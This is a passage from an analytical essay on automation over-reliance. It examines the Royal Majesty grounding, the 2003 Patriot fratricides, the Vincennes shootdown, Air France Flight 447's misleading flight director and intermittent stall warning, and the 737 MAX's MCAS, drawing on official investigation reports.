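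| Radar | Nantucket, about 10 miles away | The second officer used one radar, with a range of 6 miles |
| First buoy, about 19:20 | That it was a different buoy | The chief officer could not identify it by eye because of glare from the sun |
| Second buoy, due about 21:20 | That the ship was not on its route | The second officer did not see it but told the captain that he had |
| Red lights, from about 20:30 | Radio towers on Nantucket, too far from the route to be normally visible | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' report but did nothing |
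| Blue and white water ahead, after 22:10 | Shallow water | The second officer again did nothing |

The first buoy the chief officer expected to pass marked the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and an echo appeared on the radar at the right time and place. It probably came from another buoy, 15 miles to the west-southwest. By coincidence, the ship was by then also about 15 miles off course in that direction, assuming it had drifted at the average rate. The echo seemed to be independent confirmation of the position on the map, but it appeared where the officer expected it because the ship was off course.

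After that, the second officer interpreted each new sign as consistent with the position on the map. He later testified that he had reported seeing the buoy, though he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". At 20:42 a fishing boat tried to radio a cruise ship at a position about 17 miles from where he believed his ship was. The NTSB considered it reasonable for him not to respond, since the call did not sound urgent and the position did not seem to be his.

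The depth alarm shows how preventing unwanted alarms can also prevent necessary ones. The crew normally set it to zero in port to keep it from sounding continuously, but nobody reset it for this voyage.

The crew's failure to catch the error with Loran-C is harder to explain. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of about one mile. At the average rate of drift, the ship would already have been more than 14 miles off course by then. Loran-C showed the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing the two systems.

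The captain visited or telephoned the bridge several times that evening, looked at the paper chart and the electronic map, and asked about the buoys. But both the chart and the map used the GPS position, so however often he compared them, the chance of catching the error (d in the checking formula from the first section) was zero. Asking about the buoys could have revealed the error, but he got wrong answers.

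At 22:20 the ship suddenly veered. The captain ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar, set to a 12-mile range, and saw Nantucket. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

### Whether over-reliance explains the accident

The NTSB gave four probable causes: the officers' over-reliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them properly, flaws in the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It also blamed inadequate international standards for training and for designing, installing and testing such systems. STN Atlas offered courses on its equipment, but the cruise line bought none. The second officer had three weeks of on-the-job training, during which he probably saw few malfunctions. He had been standing watch alone for less than three weeks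 when the ship grounded.

Lützhöft and Dekker object that saying what people should have done does not explain what they did. They ask why each action made sense to the officers, given what the officers knew and could see at the time. On this view, "over-reliance" describes the officers' trust in a display that turned out to be wrong, but does not explain it. Lützhöft and Dekker also question the NTSB's criticism that the officers relied solely on the position alarm. The NTSB thought the officers probably did not know the alarm's limitation, and Lützhöft and Dekker ask why anyone would install a warning system if the crew still had to do all the checks by hand.

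A former naval navigator makes nearly the opposite complaint in Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, arguing that the NTSB focused on automation and neglected basic navigation. He thinks the overriding cause was the crew's failure to use all the information they had, and that a proper look at the radar, the depth sounder or Loran-C would have alerted them.

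Lützhöft and Dekker seem right that over-reliance itself needs explaining, although the NTSB report provides much of that explanation. It discusses the convincing map, the badly placed receiver and the officers' three and a half years of good experience with GPS on the ship. It also quotes STN Atlas's manual, which warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

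But their defence of the crew is stronger for the ocean crossing than for the last few hours. They argue that officers could hardly judge the difference between the GPS and Loran-C positions from the numbers alone, without plotting both. That is plausible for an error of a mile or two. By the evening of 10 June, however, the two longitudes must have differed by about 20 minutes of arc (a third of a degree). A normal difference near the US coast would have been less than half a minute, so a glance at both receivers would have been enough to notice the problem. The missing buoy was a good reason for the second officer to compare them, even if the map made that seem unnecessary.

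### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB stated as a general principle that the operator of a system with several modes should be able to see clearly which mode is in use and when it changes. It asked the standards bodies to create an explicit signal for positions based on dead reckoning, and asked Raytheon to make its receivers identify their mode. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to STN Atlas called for bridge systems that compare several independent position receivers and alert the crew to any change in accuracy, source or mode. It also asked the company to recommend that customers analyse every installation for possible failures and their effects. Such an analysis would probably have exposed the unread flag and the shared inputs.

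For alarms, the recommendation was simple. A critical alarm should sound continuously until someone silences it, as the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the International Council of Cruise Lines also urged. On the Royal Majesty this would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. (Air France Flight 447 had a different problem, a warning that stopped and restarted.)

However, a continuous alarm would have gone off at every brief loss of signal during the months of chopping. The crew might have learned to silence it without looking, or found a way to turn it off, as they did with the depth alarm in port. A line on the console reading "position estimated, no satellite signal since 13:11" would not have interrupted anyone and would have stayed visible after someone silenced the alarm.

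A comparison with Loran-C would also have needed a sensible threshold. Near Bermuda the two systems normally differed by half a mile to a mile, so a limit of 200 metres would have produced constant false alarms. With a two-mile limit, the ship would have had to drift between one and three miles to set off the alarm, depending on whether the normal difference added to the drift or partly cancelled it. At half a knot, that would have taken about two to six hours, leaving the crew more than a day to correct the course.

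## Misclassified aircraft on an air-defence display: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. A symbol on the crew's radar screen had shown the jet as a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to find the error, whereas the officers of the Royal Majesty had more than a day to find theirs. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot.

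### How a radar track gets its label

Patriot is the US Army's system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its radar follows an object and joins the object's successive positions into a track. The track then gets an identity, such as friend, unknown or hostile, which according to Kahn and colleagues depends on the object's location, speed, electronic emissions and response to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). In IFF, the battery sends a radio query and a device on the aircraft replies with a code. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken device doesn't reply either.

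The system also compares the flight path with stored criteria for types of missile. The two relevant types here are tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range rockets that arc up and fall on their targets, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the battery itself.

Operators can leave more or less of the work to the system:

| Setting | What the system does | What the operator does |
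|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Detects and tracks objects | Weighs the data and assigns an identity |
| Automatic identification | Also assigns the identity | Receives the identity |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Picks out and ranks threats | Must authorise each launch |
| Automatic engagement | Fires at threats that meet set conditions | Can stop the launch or abort the missile in flight |

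In semi-automatic mode, an operator who hesitates prevents a launch. In automatic mode, the same hesitation allows it.

Patriot's designers based its automatic mode on the logic of Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Patriot, by contrast with Safeguard, covers lower airspace, which is full of friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

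### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply, and the track then met every condition for firing in self-defence.

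Two separate failures had produced the label. The first was that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The second failure was in the Tornado's IFF, which probably lost its power supply. Ground crew had tested the IFF before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but certain power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The Royal Air Force had procedures for aircraft without working IFF, but the two airmen could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

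The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes may not have mattered much, though, if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's IFF in every mode.

The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of who was flying where. Their best way to discover the error was to wait, as the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

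But waiting is frightening when the label says that a missile is coming at you. The checking formula from the first section needs a change here, because a pause costs nothing if the label is wrong and may cost lives if it is right. Waiting saves more lives than it costs when

p × d × A > (1 − p) × r × B

where p is the chance that the label is wrong, d is the chance that waiting exposes the error, A is the number of people in the aircraft, r is the added risk that a real missile gets through because of the delay, and B is the number of people it would kill. Take two airmen, four soldiers, a d of 80% and an r of 20%. Waiting is then the better choice if p is above one third. The numbers are invented, but the choice always turns on p, and nothing in the inquiry's account suggests that the symbol came with any indication of whether p was 1% or 50%.

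Accounts of the Tornado shootdown differ on how long the crew had to decide and which engagement mode the system was in. The inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts three minutes between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. Both may be right if the crew's decision took up only part of those three minutes. The difference over engagement mode is harder to reconcile. The inquiry says the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they had to act. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* says Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, in which case the crew's role was to let the launch go ahead. Kahn and colleagues write that a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, but do not say which incidents.

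The two governments also blamed different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed the rules. The British list of causes is longer and includes the criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the planning of air routes. The British explanation seems better, since a missing IFF reply led to a launch only because the other conditions for firing were so easy to meet.

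### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept batteries in automatic mode with the launchers on standby. The system could then select a target but could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April, a battery near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile that did not exist, and its command centre also recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected what it took to be the same missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's summary, according to which each report made the other units "increasingly confident".

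Hawley writes that the officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired.

The Post reports that the centre ordered the launch itself. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a news report from NBC News Clone, quotes the summary as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that this broke proper procedures. If the copy is accurate, it supports Hawley.

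In Hawley's account, this was partly a case of mode confusion, like the one on the Royal Majesty. The commanders had added a human check, but it failed because the ordinary word "ready" meant "fire" in one mode and "prepare" in the other. A large indicator reading "automatic: will fire when ready" might have prevented the launch. No public account describes what the officer's screen showed about the batteries' mode, so the fault may have been in the display, in the officer's training or in an improvised procedure that nobody had practised. A second look might not have saved the pilot anyway, given how sure everyone was.

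That confidence rested on the agreement between two batteries, but they may have shared an error, as the Royal Majesty's chart and map did. Suppose each battery reports a non-existent missile once in 1,000 alerts. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million alerts. If the same disturbance causes both errors, the second report adds no evidence and the figure stays at one in 1,000.

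There are reasons to suspect a shared disturbance. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. Theodore Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, a presentation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests how it could arise when two similar radars track one aircraft. A pulse from the second radar bounces off the aircraft and reaches the first radar, which treats it as a late echo of its own pulse. A radar works out distance from delay, so a late echo appears to come from something farther away. The false target lies beyond the real one by

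(c × Δt + ΔR) / 2

where c is the speed of light, Δt is the difference in timing between the pulses and ΔR is the difference in the length of their paths. With a timing difference of 0.1 milliseconds and equal paths, this comes to 15 kilometres. At some altitudes and spacings, the false target's height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a ballistic missile.

This is a guess, as the title indicates, but it would explain why the two accounts disagree. In the official summary, the operators mistook the jet for a missile, whereas Hawley describes a false track with nothing there. A ghost of this kind would be a false track caused by the jet itself. Hawley thinks the interceptor flew towards the supposed missile, switched on its own seeker and locked on to the F/A-18 because that was the object it found.

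### A label without its grounds

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the system's "operating philosophy, protocols, displays, and software" a poor match for the conditions. Its unclassified summary does not describe the displays or explain what was wrong with them, and the full report is secret. Hawley mostly criticises the software, which he calls brittle, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. He also objects that the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision.

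The public evidence shows that the system presented wrong labels and that crews acted on them, but not whether an operator could call up the reasons for a label, how many steps that took, or whether the screen distinguished tracks that barely met the criteria from those that met them easily. Hawley reports that, as part of the Army's later reforms, instructors now teach trainees to query the system to confirm or refute a classification. This suggests that at least some of the reasons are available to an operator who asks, though a query takes time and the operator must first have a reason to doubt the label.

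Crews had more reason to doubt most tracks than they had learned to expect. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The Board points out that the radars of some 60 batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could lead to a shootdown. Patriot's two wrong engagements amount to one per 20,500 sorties, but they were two of its eleven engagements, or 18%.

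Even that figure overstates the reliability of the label on the Tornado, because all nine correct engagements were of ballistic missiles. These investigations describe Patriot engaging only one supposed anti-radiation missile, and that was the Tornado, a friendly aircraft. One event is too few to calculate a percentage, but a crew who took confidence from Patriot's record against ballistic missiles would have been relying on its performance at a different task.

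A more informative label might have read "possible anti-radiation missile: descending, no Mode 4 reply, Mode 1 not checked". This would have shown the crew that Mode 1 had not been checked and that the descent was also consistent with a jet coming in to land. It is less clear whether they could have used this information within a minute, since the busy pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments gained little from an extra alert level. An uncertain label also needs an instruction, such as to hold fire until the track changes path or comes within a certain distance.

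### Drill and doctrine as the cause

Another explanation is that the Army had taught the crews to accept the labels. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised recognising generic threats but not identifying false alarms. The Army's board of inquiry criticised an emphasis on "rote drills". Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army cut training and put less experienced people in the crews, and he thinks both crews did what they had been trained to do.

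Hawley had warned of such accidents in a paper he drafted in 1992, so he has some stake in being right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently reached similar conclusions about training.

The doctrine made sense against ballistic missiles, which leave crews little time to decide. A military timeline that Postol reproduces gives an actual warning of 30 to 45 seconds. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation, and it judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. The Army's mistake was to keep the same habits when friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

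Doctrine is a better explanation than the displays for why crews accepted the system's labels, at least on the public evidence. Several investigators describe the training in some detail, while the evidence against the displays consists of one word in a list and what the accounts leave out. A crew ordered to trust the system might well have fired even if the screen had listed the grounds for its label.

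The training explanation does not rule out the displays as a cause. Training lowered the crew's estimate of p, the chance of an error, while a bare label and a poor connection to headquarters lowered d, the chance of catching one. A sceptical crew with the same screen would have had a reason to check further but little information to check. Experience since the training reforms has not separated the two causes. Hawley reports similar errors in later tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script, but he also considers the training still too short. Separating the causes would take an experiment in which equally trained crews saw the same tracks on different displays.

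### The Vincennes: correct data, misread

In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed nearly 300 people. The ship carried Aegis, which Kahn and colleagues compare closely with Patriot. Both systems can track, identify and fire automatically. But they write that Aegis worked correctly on the Vincennes and identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew reported a descending military aircraft and fired on the basis of that report.

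Nobody accepted a wrong output, so this was not over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues present it as a bias against the automation, in line with the Navy's preference for human judgement. Their account doesn't quite support that, because it doesn't show that the crew saw the right data and chose to disbelieve it. The crew seem not to have taken the data in. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, a year earlier. People who expect an attack may see one in ambiguous signs, much as the second officer of the Royal Majesty interpreted each new sign to fit the map.

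Kahn and colleagues illustrate the Navy's scepticism with a training manual that warns IFF may malfunction. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it can't show what that ship's crew had learned. It also tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the contact has not replied correctly. Under that rule, a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed would be in much the same danger as the Tornado was.

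The Vincennes case shows that correct data in a system do not protect anyone unless the crew take them in. It leaves open whether the display was at fault. In the terms Lützhöft and Dekker used for the ship's receiver, the aircraft's climb was available, but that doesn't tell us how easily a sailor could observe it during a battle. If the screen showed only a changing altitude figure, the sailor would have to remember the previous figure to tell that the aircraft was climbing, which an upward arrow would make unnecessary.

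An Aegis crew made a similar error in December 2024, when the cruiser Gettysburg fired on friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the Navy blamed too little joint training with the rest of the strike group, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning colleagues who challenge a doubtful decision. Sailors can check one another's reading of a screen, but they have to raise their doubts before the launch for this to prevent a mistake.

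## Wrong pitch commands and an interrupted stall warning: Air France Flight 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled over the Atlantic at night and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. A synthetic voice had repeated "stall" for 54 seconds without a break, yet none of the pilots mentioned it. Like the crew of the Vincennes, they had correct information and do not seem to have taken it in. At the same time, one of them may have followed another instrument that was signaling the pilots to climb when the aircraft needed to descend.

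### From iced probes to a stall

An aircraft measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that catch the oncoming air. According to the BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French investigation, ice crystals probably blocked all three of the A330's probes for about a minute at most. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The flying pilot controlled the aircraft, while the monitoring pilot dealt with the failure and watched the instruments.

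| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The flying pilot takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
| 5 and 8 seconds | The stall warning sounds twice, each time for less than a second |
| 11 seconds | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 46 seconds | The continuous stall warning begins, at about 37,500 feet |
| About 97 seconds | The captain returns |
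| 100 seconds | The warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 263 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The BEA could not establish why he kept pulling back. He may have first pulled back in response to another false reading, because the blocked probes also made his displayed altitude drop by about 330 feet. In a simulation without his inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed.

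A wing produces lift by meeting the air at a slight angle, the angle of attack. A larger angle gives more lift up to a limit, beyond which the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface. Lift then falls and drag rises sharply. This is a stall, and the way out is to lower the nose. The angle of attack differs from pitch, the angle between the nose and the horizon. With the wings level and no wind,

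angle of attack ≈ pitch + angle of descent

In level cruise, Flight 447 had a pitch of about 2.5 degrees, so its angle of attack was about the same. The last recorded values were a pitch of 16.2 degrees, a forward speed of 107 knots and a descent rate of 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots. The aircraft was therefore descending at about 45 degrees, and adding the pitch gives an angle of attack of about 61 degrees. The pilots' displays showed the pitch but not the angle of attack.

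Losing the speed readings also removed a safeguard. Normally the A330's computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When they reject the speed readings, they switch to a reduced mode called alternate law, in which the aircraft can stall and the pilots get only a warning. The monitoring pilot read out the mode change, but the BEA thinks the flying pilot may not have understood what it meant.

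### A flight director that came back

The flight director consists of two green bars in the middle of each pilot's main display, one for roll and one for pitch. If the pitch bar is above the symbol for the aircraft, the pilot raises the nose until the two meet. The bars need consistent data from at least two of the three air-data units, so they vanished when the speeds disagreed. The flight director stayed switched on, however, and the bars returned about a second after two speeds agreed again. The autopilot would come back on only if someone pressed a button.

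The bars appeared in the following periods, and perhaps for one more second near the end:

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What the pitch bar was aiming for |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Hold the cruising altitude |
| 12–16 | Return to the cruising altitude |
| 21–31 | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute |
| 37–38 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 42–95 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 167–173 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |

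The flight director's target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, which neither pilot had asked for. The aircraft was already climbing at roughly that rate because of the pilot's mistake, and the rate had apparently become the target. Small text at the top of the display showed the new mode, but neither pilot read it out.

The flight recorder did not store the position of the bars, so the BEA had to recalculate it. This required the speed from the right-hand probe, which the recorder did not store either. The investigators reconstructed that speed from the flight computers' memory, automatic maintenance messages and the recorded data. They then calculated upper and lower limits for the bar's position by assuming first that the probe stayed frozen as long as possible, then that it thawed as early as possible. For parts of the first half-minute, they could establish only one limit. The result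 is more reliable from 42 seconds on, because the probe had thawed by then.

AIN's headline, *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands*, overstates the BEA's finding. The BEA writes that the flying pilot "likely attempted to track" the flight director bar and "could have been tempted" to follow it without checking its information. It lists the flight director as only one of several possible reasons why the crew did not respond to the stall warning.

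The timing supports this caution, because the pilot first pulled the nose up when the flight director's bars were mostly off the screen, and after they vanished again at 95 seconds he held the stick back for about another 30 seconds. The flight director therefore cannot explain why he started pulling or why he continued at the end, but it might explain why he did not lower the nose in between. The bars were visible for 49 of the 54 seconds of continuous stall warning, and could have led him to hold a pitch of about 12.5 degrees. During that time the aircraft symbol stayed close to the bar, on average slightly above it, as one would expect if he was following it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the target came from the aircraft's own climb, the symbol and the bar would have started out close together anyway.

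Pilots were also instructed to follow the flight director's bars or switch the flight director off. The procedure for unreliable speeds begins by making sure that it is off, but the crew never called for that procedure. The bars may have been more convincing after they reappeared, because pilots can reasonably take their return as a sign that the data are good again. At 42 seconds the data were good and the computers calculated the bars correctly, but for a target that nobody had chosen and that the aircraft could not safely reach.

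### A stall warning that stopped when the nose went up

The stall warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack. When all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle readings as invalid, because the sensors need enough airflow to work properly. Without a valid reading, the warning cannot sound. This rule prevents false alarms, for example while an aircraft is taxiing.

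Flight 447 was moving much faster than 60 knots, but the air was coming from so far below that the forward-facing probes caught little of it. The warning therefore responded to the pilot's actions in reverse:

| | Pilot raises the nose | Pilot lowers the nose |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Rises further | Falls, but stays above 35 degrees |
| Measured speed | Drops below 60 knots | Rises above 60 knots |
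| Angle readings | Invalid | Valid |
| Stall warning | Stops | Sounds again |

The warning came back ten times after it first stopped. At least twice, the flying pilot seems to have responded by pulling back again, which silenced it.

The BEA found that the angle of attack was above the threshold every time the stall warning sounded, so the warning's positive predictive value on this flight was 100%. From 100 seconds on, the aircraft was stalled until it hit the sea, so every silence in that period was a miss and the negative predictive value was zero. The displays did not distinguish these silences from the normal silence of a safe flight, which made this a silent failure, like the Royal Majesty's lost signal.

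This flaw probably did not cause the crash, since the warning had sounded for 54 seconds before it first stopped. By then the angle of attack was more than 40 degrees and, according to the BEA, it was doubtless too late to recover. The flaw may have done more to mislead the captain, who returned to the cockpit a few seconds before the warning stopped and then heard it only in bursts.

At the start, the iced probes had interfered with the warning in a different way. Its threshold depends on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, and the false low speeds raised it to about 10 degrees. The BEA calculated that the second short warning should have lasted about two seconds longer and been followed by a third of about two seconds. Instead, the pilots heard fragments, and the monitoring pilot asked, "What is that?"

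The BEA suggests that keeping the stall warning working throughout the flight might help. One way would be to leave an alarm on until a valid reading shows a safe angle of attack. But if the sensors failed during a brief alarm, it would keep sounding even after the angle became safe. A light reading "stall warning unavailable" would avoid this problem but add another message for a crew that already had too many.

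### Too many alarms and a competing explanation

In the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, an altitude alert sounded for 34 seconds and the stall warning for about two. The altitude alert, a musical chord, continued into the stall. Meanwhile, the monitoring pilot was reading messages from a seven-line screen. The messages included the disconnected autopilot, the loss of automatic thrust and the change to alternate law, but not the disagreement between the measured speeds, which the computers had detected. Kahn and colleagues treat this flurry of alerts as the main design fault. A single line reading "speeds unreliable" would have pointed the crew to the right procedure, and they might then have switched off the flight director.

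The displays also did little to confirm the stall warning. The speed scale normally has a red and black strip that marks the stall speed, but the strip disappeared when the computers rejected the speed readings. The only visual sign was a general warning light that could have meant many other things. The BEA cites research in which people tended to favour what they saw when it conflicted with what they heard, especially under a heavy workload.

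Several cues may have suggested to the flying pilot that the aircraft was going too fast rather than stalling. The message screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum. At about the time the stall warning began, an arrow on his speed display indicated rapid acceleration, because the speed reading had jumped back up as the probe thawed. The aircraft was also shaking. His training material associated shaking with both excessive speed and a stall, although on the A330 it happens only near a stall. About 51 seconds after the continuous warning began, he said, "I have the impression we have speed," and then reduced the thrust to idle.

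The pilots had better evidence in their three speed displays, which all agreed again from about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. They showed 185 knots, about 90 knots below the speed before the failure. But the pilots had just concluded that their speed readings were lost, and there was no message that the readings were usable again. Displays can cause trouble in this way, as well as by failing to show a fault.

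### Trusting the bars and doubting the alarm

The two cues differed in ways that help explain how one pilot could over-rely on the first and disregard the second:

| | Flight director | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| How it reached the pilot | Bars in the middle of the display | A voice and a cricket sound |
| Experience with it | In use for most of every flight | Almost never heard, even in training |
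| What it conveyed | An exact movement to make | A danger, with the response left to memory |
| Fit with a fear of flying too fast | Good | Poor |

These judgements also reinforced each other. If the pitch bar was correctly pointing up, the stall warning was wrong, so the longer the pilots trusted the bar, the less believable the warning became.

Other crews had doubted the warning too. The BEA studied 13 earlier flights on which A330s or A340s temporarily lost reliable speeds, and the stall warning sounded on nine of them. Almost all crews who heard it found it surprising and irrelevant. In cruise, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the warning threshold, so in alternate law a gust can set off a brief warning that needs no strong response. Laboratory participants also complied less after false alarms, but they had heard dozens of them. Most pilots have hardly ever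 heard this warning, so they are more likely to doubt it because a stall seems impossible than because the warning has been wrong before. Many believed that an Airbus could not stall, which is true while the normal protections are working.

The flying pilot may have complied with the stall warning but remembered the wrong response. He applied full thrust when the warning began, and the pitch of about 12.5 degrees matches the stall procedure for take-off. Near the ground, the engines have enough spare power to speed the aircraft up with its nose raised, but at 38,000 feet they did not.

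The accident was therefore only partly a case of over-reliance. If the pilot followed the flight director bars without checking them, that was over-reliance. Leaving the computers to prevent a stall after they had stopped doing so was also over-reliance, but discounting the stall warning was under-reliance.

### Training, shock and teamwork

Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable speeds in a simulator within the previous six months. The exercise was set shortly after take-off, with the normal protections working and no alarms, conditions very different from those they met over the Atlantic. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The BEA attributes the first excessive stick movements largely to the shock of the autopilot disconnecting, which simulator sessions with a known scenario cannot reproduce.

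The pilots also coordinated poorly. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The monitoring pilot then went back to looking for the fault. Neither pilot could easily see how the other was moving his stick. The monitoring pilot later switched his colleague's speed display to another source, hoping to give him a correct reading. The original source was about to recover, so the switch prolonged the false reading.

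The earlier flights are the best evidence that the displays alone did not cause the accident. Their crews faced similar failures and also rarely used the proper procedure, but they held a cruising attitude or descended, and none of the flights crashed. Another case, a 2003 flight by the airline TAM, most resembles Flight 447. Both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the stall warning sounded repeatedly. They responded by pushing the nose down hard, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude.

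The warning was therefore good enough for some startled pilots. The BEA nevertheless concludes that the warning's design, together with how airlines train pilots, does not produce the right response reliably enough. That seems right, since a last line of defence has to work for crews who have already lost track of what is happening.

The BEA asked the European and American aviation authorities to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, which would have shown the pilots the stall directly and added a visual cue to the spoken warning. It also questioned whether the flight director should come back on without a pilot's action, and recommended that flight recorders store the position of the flight director's bars. It called for pilots to practise recognising and recovering from stalls regularly, including at high altitude.

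### Hard limits, soft limits and the 737 MAX

Airbus and Boeing differ in how much authority they give the pilot. Kahn and colleagues describe Airbus's limits as hard and Boeing's as soft. Airbus's computers normally block commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe range, while Boeing's warn the pilot but can be overridden. Both manufacturers' aircraft have good safety records, and Kahn and colleagues argue that either approach can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots.

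Hard limits are most dangerous when they disappear, because pilots who have always had them get little practice near the edge of the safe range. Kahn and colleagues report concerns that such protection erodes flying skills. The A330 also gave Flight 447's pilots less physical feedback than an older aircraft would have. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to keep pulling the stick further back to hold altitude as the speed drops. In the A330's alternate law, the computers make that adjustment, so the aircraft can slow down into a stall without anyone touching the stick.

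Boeing departed from its own approach with the 737 MAX by adding software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when the measured angle of attack was too high. False readings from an angle-of-attack sensor triggered the software repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

On Flight 447 the computers rejected angle-of-attack readings that correctly showed a stall, whereas on the 737 MAX the software accepted readings that falsely indicated a stall was near. Setting a rule for rejecting data involves the same tradeoff as setting an alarm's threshold. A strict rule discards good readings in unusual conditions, while a lax one accepts bad readings from a broken sensor. Comparing several independent sensors makes the choice easier, though it did not help when ice blocked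 all three of the A330's airspeed probes.

Kahn and colleagues include the 737 MAX in their case study of how design can lead to automation bias, but their account does not show that the pilots over-relied on automation. They write that pilots could override MCAS but that Boeing had not explained the change to them well. In both crashes, the pilots did not accept what the software was doing and struggled to bring the nose back up. They also quote an NTSB finding that pilots' reactions on the two flights, and on a third that narrowly avoided a crash, did not match the assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessment. Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise and correct a fault in the software.

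## Driver assistance and the warnings it gives: Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Carmakers that sell driver assistance, like Boeing with the 737 MAX, rely on the person at the controls to correct the system's errors, but that person can be anyone with a driving licence. The best-known systems are Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). US investigators have documented more than 200 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard.

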